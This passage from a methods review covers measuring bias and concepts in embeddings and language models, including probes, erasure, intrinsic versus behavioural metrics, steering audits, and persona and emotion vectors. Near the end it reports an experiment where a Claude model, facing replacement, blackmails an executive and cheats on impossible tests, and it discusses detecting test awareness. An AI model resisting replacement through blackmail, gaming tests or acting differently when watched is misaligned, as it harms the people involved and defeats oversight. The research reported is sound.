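- The subtraction must cover every difference x − y in the set of pairs, not just their first principal component.
- Nobody may rescale the vectors to length 1 beforehand, because their lengths carry information about the table.

Real embeddings fail the second condition, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' procedure fails the last two.

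Even when all four conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the word pairs in the set. In an example from Ethayarajh and colleagues, debiasing with man and woman guarantees nothing about policeman and policewoman, because the difference between those two vectors may point in a different direction. They suggest that this is why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster the words.

The guarantee constrains the similarity between words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" even less. A text could mention nurses equally often near "she" and near "he", and still use "nurse" and "receptionist" in similar sentences. So the theorem and the clustering results are compatible. Both hold in the invented space, where "nurse" is equally close to "she" and "he" but the third number still sorts the jobs.

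A natural response is to subtract more directions. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) removed increasing numbers of principal components of the differences between gendered word pairs from GloVe, word2vec and FastText. Direct bias fell sharply after they removed the first component, while WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again. The words also lost more of their original neighbours as more components were removed.

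Direct bias is a projection on a gender direction, so removing nearly the same direction is bound to bring it close to zero. The collapse is therefore weak evidence for Kresin and colleagues' claim that direct bias lies mostly in one dimension. The WEAT result is more informative because subtracting the direction does not guarantee it, although WEAT has the flaws described earlier.

### What a probe at chance has ruled out

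Newer erasure methods try to stop probes from detecting a concept, rather than just remove the vectors' projection onto a direction. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change to a set of vectors that removes all correlation with a concept. If the concept has two values, both groups end up with the same average vector. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls the result linear guardedness, and notes that LEACE rescales the space and then removes at most one direction for such a concept.

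Two groups can have the same average score along a direction and still differ. Suppose three vectors in one group score 0, 0 and 0, and three in the other score −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen member of the first outscores a randomly chosen member of the second two times in three. The averages can also be equal overall but differ within each class of a task. If female applicants score high among accepted applications and low among rejected ones, and male applicants the reverse, anyone who knows the decision can use the score to predict gender.

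Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, compared a probe with two "indicator tasks", measures that need no training. They took BERT's vectors for words in context, left out explicitly gendered words, and labelled the 10,000 vectors at each end of the gender direction as feminine or masculine. They then applied RLACE, a method that searches for a projection that stops linear classifiers from predicting gender.

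| Measure | Before erasure | After erasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 99.95% | 48.7% |
| WEAT effect size, career and family words | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Correlation between a word's old gender score and its neighbours' | 0.638 | 0.601 |

The bias appears completely erased when measured with the probe, but almost unchanged on the other measures. Levy and colleagues conclude that the remaining bias is not linear, so a linear probe can't detect it.

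This explanation fits the neighbour measure better than WEAT. For vectors of equal length, the group difference in WEAT is a linear score, so it should vanish if the two groups have the same average vector. The probe and WEAT may therefore have been applied to different words. The neighbour measure also has a weakness. BERT produces a new vector each time a word occurs, so many of a vector's neighbours may be the same word in other sentences, usually with the same label. The experiment is good evidence that a probe performing at chance doesn't prove that gender bias is gone, but weaker evidence about how much of it survived.

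### When there is too little to detect

A probe can also miss a concept because few of the texts contain any sign of it. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out when this happens. They consider texts about two groups, in which only a share α of the texts mention the group and the rest carry no trace of it. AUROC compares a random text from each side. If mentions are easy to detect, a good probe ranks the two texts correctly whenever at least one has a mention, and guesses otherwise. Neither has one with probability (1 − α)², so

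highest possible AUROC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

When 30% of texts contain a mention, the highest possible AUROC is 0.755. Even a nonlinear probe could not exceed this, because the other texts contain nothing for it to detect. Hai and Li tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters on gender, race, religion and age. The AUROC was 1.000 in every case when all the texts had a mention, and between 0.67 and 0.73 for the same models when 30% did.

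They also derived the smallest share of marked texts that a test can reliably detect. For weak signals it is

α* ≈ 2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here n is the number of test texts, and s is the distance between the two groups' average vectors relative to the spread within each group. Setting z₁ to 1.64 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With s = 1 and 300 texts, about 30% of the texts must be marked. If the mentions are obvious, s no longer matters, and 5–6% is enough for a 50% chance of detection. These figures are for the best possible probe. In simulations, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times as many marked texts.

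When a test falls below the threshold, Hai and Li recommend reporting that it was "underpowered", not that the model is "unbiased". Their experiments measure only whether a probe detects phrases such as "young employee". Detecting such phrases isn't bias, so the experiments support the statistics more than any conclusion about these models. But the statistics apply to any probe. If only one test prompt in twenty reveals that it is a test, failing to detect test awareness on 100 prompts is very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

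### Removal as a test of use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether a model relies on the information a probe can read. They removed grammatical information from BERT's activations and measured how well the model still predicted words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probe did no better than always guessing the most common label.

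A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Removing this information did not change BERT's word prediction accuracy of 94%. Removing information about basic parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 62%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

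The result for phrases applies to one point in the model, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. The result also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4.

The comparison with random directions is essential because the procedure can remove many dimensions. For grammatical relations, such as subject and object, it removed 738 of BERT's 768. This lowered accuracy to 7%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%.

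Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with methods that remove fewer directions. For each label, mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average of that label's vectors to the average of all the others. It needed 41 directions for grammatical relations, while the repeated probes needed 779. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets. The unaltered model scored 94.1%.

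| Property | Repeated probes | Mean projection | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Basic parts of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With repeated probes, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those drops are not evidence that the model uses those properties. The newer methods did more damage than random removal every time. But they reduced the drop for grammatical relations from 85 points to 15 or 7, so most of the original drop came from removing other information along with the property.

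Removing random directions may be too weak a control. Directions that separate labels usually carry more of the variation in the activations than random ones do, so removing them changes the vectors more. A stricter control removes random directions that carry about as much variation as the targeted ones.

### Necessity, sufficiency and redundant copies

Steering studies increasingly both add and remove a direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains that adding a direction shows that it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. For a behaviour the paper calls derailing, removing the direction at all 80 layers reduced derailing from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one run, and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but preserved the behaviour.

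Removing a direction gives better evidence that a model uses it than steering alone does. However, Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that removing a single direction does not establish necessity. Suppose a model stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). If later layers read the first copy, performance collapses even though the second copy still holds the value. If they read the second copy, performance doesn't change, even though the model needs the value.

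Jiang found both patterns in small networks trained on simple tasks. In two tasks, one of which was to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, the networks lost at most 5% of their accuracy above chance when the probe's direction was removed. This suggested that they didn't use the information, but a new probe trained after the removal could read it as well as before. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, up to 100 of the 128. In nine of ten combinations of task and network, this removed 78–98% of the accuracy above chance, compared with at most 4% for random directions, which showed that the first result was a false negative.

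On a third task, counting open brackets, removing one direction reduced one network's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe could still read the count perfectly. The network was relying on a particular copy of the count, so the drop in accuracy didn't show that it would fail without the information.

Repeated removal also has limits. In larger, pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reduced the probe's accuracy to chance before reaching Jiang's cap of 256 directions. One small network still solved the odd-or-even task after a probe could no longer detect the answer at that layer, perhaps because the information survived in a nonlinear form.

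A model can also use a direction without needing it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that even in ordinary operation, each layer in five of seven model families partly cancels what the previous one added, and adjusts how much it cancels to the strength of that addition. Removing a direction at one layer can therefore change what the next layers do, and behaviour may stay the same because those layers compensated.

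Removing the direction at every layer prevents later layers from adding it back, but it can cause more damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) impaired small models in 54 ways and found a direction for each impairment. Removing that direction after every layer also changed the unimpaired model's answers in all 54 cases. So when removal made an impairment disappear, that was not evidence that the impairment had worked through the direction.

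The direction that best detects a concept may also be a poor one to remove. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), the direction that best separated the two classes had the least effect when removed. Jiang found the same mismatch across layers. In one pretrained model, the probe predicted bracket depth best at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

A removal result is therefore hard to interpret without training a new probe afterwards. The conclusion depends on both outcomes:

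| New probe after removal | Behaviour, compared with matched random removal | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still reads the concept | Changes more | The model relies on the removed directions, but might manage without them if it used another copy |
| Still reads the concept | Changes no more | None about use |
| At chance, with enough data to detect the concept | Changes more | The model needs something in the removed directions, either the concept or a property that varies with it |
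| At chance, with enough data to detect the concept | Changes no more | The model can do without the linearly readable form of the concept at that layer |

If a researcher removes the test-awareness direction built from 16 pairs of prompts and the model behaves as before, the model may still be using information about whether it is being tested. Checking this requires training the new probe on hundreds more prompts from varied sources, because the original 32 are too few. If the behaviour does change, the researcher should also try removing the rival directions recommended for steering, such as the one for formality.

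## Comparing internal scores with behaviour and outside facts

A bias score can be reliable, and can read zero when there is no bias, but still fail to predict how a system treats people. To check whether it does predict this, researchers have to compare the score with something outside the vectors. They can test whether systems built on higher-scoring embeddings make more biased decisions, or compare the scores with facts about the world, such as the share of nurses who are women. A score may pass one check and fail the other. For example, an embedding's scores can closely match employment statistics even when the decisions of the program that uses it don't depend on gender.

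### Pushing embeddings towards and away from bias

Researchers working on debiasing embeddings long assumed that a lower internal score would make systems fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it on hundreds of trained models.

They used two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. A biased system does better on "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" than on the same sentence with "she". The second was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where bias meant a difference in accuracy between tweets aimed at different groups, such as men and women. They measured both precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall, the share of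 hateful tweets that the system flags.

To get embeddings with varying amounts of bias, the researchers used two methods to raise or lower the bias in each one. The first was to delete a small part of the training text. Deleting sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" reduces the bias, while deleting ones like "She was a talented analyst" increases it. The second was to move finished vectors closer together or further apart. After each change, they recomputed WEAT, trained a new system on the embedding and measured the system's bias.

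If WEAT predicted behaviour, the two scores should have risen together in every condition. The clearest case was coreference with word2vec embeddings, where the correlation was moderate. FastText, which builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences, showed no significant correlation. For English hate speech, the pooled results showed no relationship because opposite correlations cancelled out. On recall, the correlation was moderately positive when the researchers had moved finished vectors and moderately negative when they had edited the text. For gender bias in Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation.

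This design tests whether lowering WEAT scores makes a system less biased, and with these methods it doesn't reliably. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing, though they still consider it useful for studying bias in human texts. The result could mean that internal scores are uninformative about behaviour, or that these word lists were wrong for these tasks.

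### Taking the words from the task

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, argue for the second explanation. One of the standard WEAT lists compares mathematics with the arts, while the coreference test is about physicians and secretaries. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings and took the words for WEAT from the task data. They also added a comparison between tweets that sound African American and tweets that sound White. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the system's bias:

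| Task | WEAT with words from the task | WEAT with standard lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coreference | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, by gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, by race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, the two columns differ both in the choice of words and in how Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings, so the choice of words may not fully explain the difference in results. They altered the embeddings using an expanded list of the task's own words for the first column and an expanded list of the standard words for the second. Moving "physician" towards "he" changes both the WEAT score for those words and the way a system resolves "he". The high correlations therefore show that both scores respond to the same alteration, but not that WEAT would correctly rank unaltered embeddings.

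Even when an internal score correlates highly with behaviour, a score of zero doesn't mean the behaviour is unbiased. When WEAT was 0, the coreference systems still did better on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 measure that combines precision and recall. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against replacing the behavioural test with WEAT.

They suggest that hate speech is harder to predict because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, and WEAT measures only the words. The relationship may be weak rather than absent, though. They had predicted which way precision and recall would move if WEAT mattered, and with words from the task, all eight correlations have the predicted sign, although only one is statistically significant. The eight results aren't independent, because precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions, but the pattern is worth testing on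 a larger scale.

### The same score on different data

Even a strong correlation can depend on the text used to compute the internal score. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) studied versions of the language model RoBERTa trained to predict people's occupations from their biographies. Some versions were trained on biographies that were balanced by gender or had no words like "he" and "she". The internal score was how easily a probe could extract gender from the activations.

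The internal and behavioural scores had an r² of 0.567 (a correlation of about 0.75) when both came from the same biographies. When the internal score came from the coreference sentences instead, r² fell to 0.025 (a correlation of about 0.16).

Perhaps what matters for biographies is how the model represents gender in biographies, in which case the first score was the right one. Or perhaps using the same texts for both scores inflated their agreement. Testing on a new set of biographies would distinguish between these possibilities, because it would change the examples but keep the kind of text the same.

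The behavioural score can also depend heavily on the test set. Orgad and Belinkov tested whether the precision gap between women and men in each profession correlated with the share of women in that profession in the training data. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, but −0.80 and −0.89 on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in every profession. An internal score that agreed with the original result would have disagreed with the other two, so a behavioural score is not automatically more trustworthy than an internal one.

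### What matched the employment figures

Comparisons with facts about the world went better. Caliskan and colleagues scored occupations by their closeness to female and male words and compared the scores with official statistics. In Popular Science's *Language is training artificial intelligence to replicate human bias*, Caliskan put the correlation at 90% for 50 occupations, using 2015 US figures. An early draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), reports that the method also recovers the proportion of women among people with a given first name.

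A British check, *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), used 62 occupations and different lists of gender words, and found a weaker correlation of 0.57 with the actual balance of men and women in each job. The size of the correlation clearly depends on the set-up, but both results are much too strong to be due to chance.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison back to 1910. They used an existing set of embeddings, each trained on texts from one decade, and compared the position of each occupation with census data for the same decade. They also looked at ethnic groups, using common surnames, and at surveys in which people rated adjectives as masculine or feminine. They report r², which is converted here to correlations:

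| What they compared with the embedding | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Women's share of US occupations, 2015 | 0.71 |
| The same, for professional occupations only | 0.77 |
| Women's share of US occupations, each decade from 1910 to 1990 | at least 0.35 |
| Hispanic Americans' share of occupations, 2010 | 0.53 |
| Asian Americans' share of occupations, 2010 | 0.25 |
| Ratings of adjectives, 1977 and 1990 | at least 0.31 |

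The average score of the occupations also moved towards women from the 1950s to the 1990s, as more women entered them. This trend is weaker evidence than the table, because any two quantities that rise over the same few decades will match, and Garg and colleagues used a regression to put the two on a common scale. The comparison of many occupations within each decade is stronger evidence, because a general drift in the texts or the training method would shift all the occupations together and leave the correlation within a decade unchanged.

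They also found that the relationship between an occupation's score and the gender makeup of its workforce stayed about the same over the century. In every decade, occupations with equal numbers of women and men were closer to words for men than to words for women. That could reflect how people wrote about work, but it could also result from the higher frequency of male words, which had a similar effect in the tests on shuffled text.

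A score that matches employment figures may measure stereotypes rather than employment, because stereotypes about jobs partly follow who does them. In the 2017 preprint *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg and colleagues predicted embedding scores from both the actual share of women in each job and crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically female the job is. The ratings remained a strong predictor (p < 0.00001), but the actual share no longer added anything significant (p > 0.2).

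These studies support the claim that gender associations can be read from word vectors for a wide range of jobs, not just in a few selected analogies. They provide no evidence about what a system would do with those associations.

### Names on Twitter

A bias score can match outside facts because of a confound. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained one embedding on a sample from all the areas, then continued the training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. In each area's embedding, they used WEAT to measure whether Black names were closer to unpleasant words than White names were. They compared the results with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation.

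All five correlations were highly significant, and they survived controls for poverty, education, population and region. The last column of the table adjusts only for how often Black names appeared in an area's tweets, relative to White names:

| Measure for the area | No controls | Standard controls | Name frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implicit bias, from reaction times | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
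| Explicit bias, from questions about warmth | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically significant. Van Loon and colleagues attribute the original correlations to word frequency. Embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency, and unpleasant words are rarer than pleasant ones. Where few Black Americans live, Black names are rare on Twitter, so they end up closer to unpleasant words whatever people write about them. The share of Black residents is also related to the racial attitudes, so the embedding scores correlate with those attitudes too.

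Areas with more racial resentment, more opposition to affirmative action and more segregation had lower anti-Black scores, the reverse of what a measure of prejudice should show. A researcher who had compared the scores only with implicit and explicit bias would have found two correlations of 0.23, both in the expected direction, and might have declared the scores valid.

Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all the correlations. This is convincing for implicit bias, where the figure falls from 0.23 to 0.06. It is less convincing for segregation, where the figure is −0.12 with either set of controls, though it is no longer significant with the second. In these data, WEAT added little to a simple count of names, but a small relationship may remain.

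### BiasLens

The appeal of an internal score is that nobody has to build a behavioural test for every concept. BiasLens, which Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, brings that idea to language models. To measure gender bias about doctors, it needs a vector for each of three concepts: doctor, male and female. It builds each vector as follows:

1. Another language model writes 150 sentences about the concept.
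2. A linear probe at every layer learns to separate these sentences from random text.
3. BiasLens steers the model along the probes' directions until each probe is 99.9% confident that the concept is present.
4. A sparse autoencoder breaks the final activations, with and without steering, into separate features. The difference between the two sets of features is the concept's vector.

The bias score is then

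|cos(doctor, male) − cos(doctor, female)|

This is close to the first step of WEAT, with one vector in place of each word list. Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the bias. It also means random errors in the vectors push the score above zero, so a small positive score cannot be interpreted without a null baseline.

The paper's abstract claims strong agreement with traditional bias measures, with a rank correlation above 0.85. The behavioural comparisons are more mixed. They concern how models classify the sentiment of restaurant and film reviews, depending on whether the review mentions a concept such as food or service:

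| Behavioural measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in classification quality | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gap in recognising positive reviews | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Sensitivity to changed wording | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Gap in overall predictions | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The twelve correlations average 0.43, and only four exceed 0.85. Each covers just six concepts. If BiasLens ranked six concepts at random, it would reach 0.94 or higher once in 120 attempts, so the best results are probably not all luck. But the correlation of −0.94 is just as unlikely to be luck.

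The behavioural measures are part of the problem. In Llama, two of them had a correlation of −0.94, so no internal score could have agreed with both. The design can show that BiasLens tracks a particular behavioural measure in a particular model, and the most promising such measure is the gap in classification quality. But the design gives little support for using BiasLens where no behavioural test exists, which is the method's main purpose. For example, the paper reports that Gemma 2 2B links surgery unequally to public and private insurance, with a score of 0.11. This score does not show whether the model would recommend surgery differently for the two groups of patients.

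### Steering as an audit

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, measure bias directly from the model's decisions. An ordinary audit changes the applicant's gender in the text and checks whether the decision changes. Their audit leaves gender out of the text and changes it inside the model. They remove the activation's component along a gender direction, then add the direction back at eleven strengths, from strongly masculine to strongly feminine. The bias score is the slope of the model's decision against that strength.

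They tried this on simulated decisions about credit, criminal trials, university admissions and medical questions. In admissions and medicine, both kinds of audit found little bias in most models. In credit and criminal trials, steering sometimes showed a large effect where changing the text had shown almost none.

To see whether the hidden effect was real, they left out any statement of gender and instead gave loan applicants first names, ranging from those given almost only to boys to those given almost only to girls. The table compares these results with those for criminal trials, where the text either stated the defendant's race or implied it through dialect. A positive number means that the model rates women as worse credit risks or, in the trials, convicts Black defendants more often. All figures are in percentage points.

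| Decision and model | Stated in the text | Implied by name or dialect | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Credit, Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Credit, Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Credit, Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |
| Conviction, Llama 3.1 8B | −14.44 | −1.41 | 3.21 |
| Conviction, Ministral 8B | −7.78 | −0.29 | 6.61 |
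| Conviction, Qwen2.5 7B | −6.35 | −1.88 | 2.25 |
| Conviction, Saul-7B | −14.70 | 2.91 | 19.66 |

The credit results are good evidence for the method. Steering and names shifted the results the same way in all four models, even in Fin-Llama3, where stating the gender gave the opposite result. A name can also suggest age or class, but the names' projections on the gender direction correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of girls among the babies given each name, so the direction does carry information about gender.

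In the conviction results, however, steering suggests bias against Black defendants in three of the four models, while both changes to the text suggest bias in the opposite direction. No ordinary input in these experiments therefore confirms that bias. In Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, steering and dialect agree on the direction, but the steering score dropped from 19.66 to 4.62 when the race vector came from a different dataset. Cyberey and colleagues note that the models often assigned a sentence to a different racial group from the one in the dataset, which may explain why stating race and implying it gave conflicting results. This mismatch also raises doubts about what the race vector represents.

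They also checked whether steering disturbed the rest of the decision. In the credit task, the influence of variables such as credit history and savings changed by at most 0.01, on a scale where 1 means that one variable explains all the variation. This suggests that steering had few side effects, but it doesn't show that the vector is specific to gender, because a vector that raised every applicant's risk equally, for any reason, would also leave the influence of the other variables unchanged.

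A steering audit shows how a decision would change if the model's activations moved along a direction. It doesn't show that real applications move them that far, and the size of its score depends on how the auditors scale the vector. It may be most useful for suggesting biases that auditors can then look for with ordinary text, as Cyberey and colleagues did with the names.

### Surnames and decisions in eight models

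*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests a similar inference without examining the model's internals. Both measurements come from prompts, so the study bears on whether associations predict decisions, and only indirectly on probes or steering.

Some Chilean surnames are associated with the country's elite. Eight language models distributed 100 points among possible universities or types of school for a person with a given surname. Every model gave elite surnames more points for high-status outcomes than common surnames, with gaps ranging from 6 points (GPT-5.4 Nano) to 62 points (Gemini 3.6 Flash). Rare surnames without elite associations didn't get the same advantage, so rarity alone doesn't explain the gap.

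The same models then scored made-up candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, and everything else stayed the same. In five models, the difference in scores was less than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction, a threshold Abdullah X had set in advance. The estimates for the other three models were imprecise or borderline, and none showed a large elite advantage.

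Across the eight models, association and decision effects had a correlation of 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, which includes a strong relationship. The estimate also depends heavily on the two GPT-5.4 models, which account for about 70% of the variation in the decision effects, although neither model's effect is distinguishable from zero. Comparing 80 combinations of surname pair and model gave a more precise estimate of 0.07, but there was still little variation in decisions to predict.

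The individual models' results are more informative than the correlation. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, but the difference in its decisions was only −0.01 points, so a strong association doesn't necessarily lead to biased decisions. The models had clear evidence from the candidates' records and, in the main test, explicit weights for each part of it. Removing the weights didn't produce a reliable elite advantage either, but surnames could still matter when the evidence is limited.

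### Running a fair comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an internal score for test awareness predicts how much a model changes its behaviour when someone is testing it. The researcher needs a comparison that could fairly show either result.

The internal score and the behavioural test should concern the same kind of situation. If the direction comes from prompts about an oversight team, the behavioural test should vary whether an oversight team is watching. Researchers should also write down beforehand whether they expect the two to be positively or negatively related.

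Researchers should use one set of prompts to define the direction, a second to compute the internal score, and a third to measure behaviour, with all three drawn from the same range of situations. If they alter models to create differences in test awareness, they should use a fourth set of prompts to do so, and report results for the unaltered models separately.

**Enough models.** For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual 5% threshold, the number of models needed is about

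n = 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. This gives 10 models for a correlation of 0.8, 29 for 0.5 and 85 for 0.3. Closely related models count for less, because they tend to share both their activations and their habits.

**Uncertainty on both sides.** Noise in either score hides a real relationship. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, then

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

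If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the researcher should expect to observe a correlation of only 0.44. The problem is severe for test awareness, where Noël got a reliability of 0.018 from one framing and one set of items. With a reliability that low, even a true correlation of 1 with a perfectly measured behaviour would appear as about 0.13. The researcher should therefore estimate both reliabilities, using several framings for the internal score and repeated runs for the behaviour, before concluding that the score and the behaviour are unrelated.

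If a correlation appears, researchers should check how well a simpler measurement predicts the same outcome. On Twitter, a count of names did almost as well as WEAT. For test awareness, the obvious measurement to compare is model size, because larger models may both score higher and adapt more to their situation. The internal score is useful only if it still predicts behaviour among models of similar size.

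## Judging claims about a model's traits, emotions and values

A direction can pass every check described so far and still represent something other than a property of the model. An "evil" direction might represent the subject of a text, the temperament of a character in it, or a disposition of the model writing it. Anyone who makes claims about a model's traits or values needs evidence that distinguishes these possibilities. Most current evidence comes from work on character traits and emotions.

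### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. They start from a description of a trait in ordinary language, such as evil or sycophancy, and turn it into a direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* uses a version of their recipe:

1. Write five pairs of instructions, one to show the trait and one to suppress it, and 20 questions that give the trait a chance to appear.
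2. Have the model answer the questions under each instruction.
3. Have another language model score the answers, and keep only the coherent ones that express the intended persona.
4. Average the activations over the words of each answer, and subtract the average for the suppressing side from the average for the other.

Researchers use the result to steer models, monitor the effects of further training and filter training data, but it is less clear what the result measures. The paper treats a persona as a "behavioral disposition", but notes that researchers in the field use the word interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character".

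In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the method to 53 traits in the open models Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if the model starts lower and steering adds at least 10 points, and intractable if steering adds less or the recipe fails. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Of 19 general personality traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss.

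Zeng and colleagues conclude that the vectors are more useful for showing how training has shaped a model than for controlling it. But the label "natural" depends little on the vectors. A trait that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points, so it counts as natural whatever the vector does. The scores also came from gpt-oss, which graded its own answers as well as Qwen's.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

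In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the directions that account for most of the variation in emotionally neutral conversations.

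The stories could not use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. This matters because Keeman (2026) had objected in *Whether, Not Which* that studies of emotion in language models used texts with explicit emotion words, so a supposed detector of grief might only detect the word "devastated". Sofroniew and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and only the dose changes. In the later layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg.

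They then compared the vectors with the model's preferences. The model chose between every pair of 64 activities, and they turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Activity along the "blissful" vector correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and activity along "hostile" at −0.74. With 171 vectors to choose from, the best correlation would reach roughly 0.3 by luck if the 64 activities were independent. But the activities came in eight categories, such as helpful and unsafe, and if only the categories mattered, luck could produce a correlation of about 0.8.

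The steering results are therefore better evidence. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would now win 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the steering effects correlated at 0.85 with the original correlations. However, the vectors may change either the model's preference for an activity or how pleasant the activity seems to it.

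Steering had its most striking effects on misbehaviour. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of an activation, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. Adding "calm" also lowered the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%. On seven programming tasks with impossible tests, the model cheated in about 5% of runs with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted and about 70% with it strongly added.

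The other emotions serve as rival vectors here. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect of "desperate" is not just that of any negative emotion. Adding a lot of anger also reduced blackmail, but only because the model told the whole company about the affair instead, which didn't count as blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the scenario on an early version of the model because the released one recognises such tests too often to blackmail anyone. The experiment therefore shows what the vector can do to that version, but provides little evidence of how often the released model would misbehave.

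The claim that the model has "functional emotions" means that the model expresses itself and behaves like a person influenced by an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts produce this behavior. It is not a claim that the model feels anything.

### The text, the character and the model

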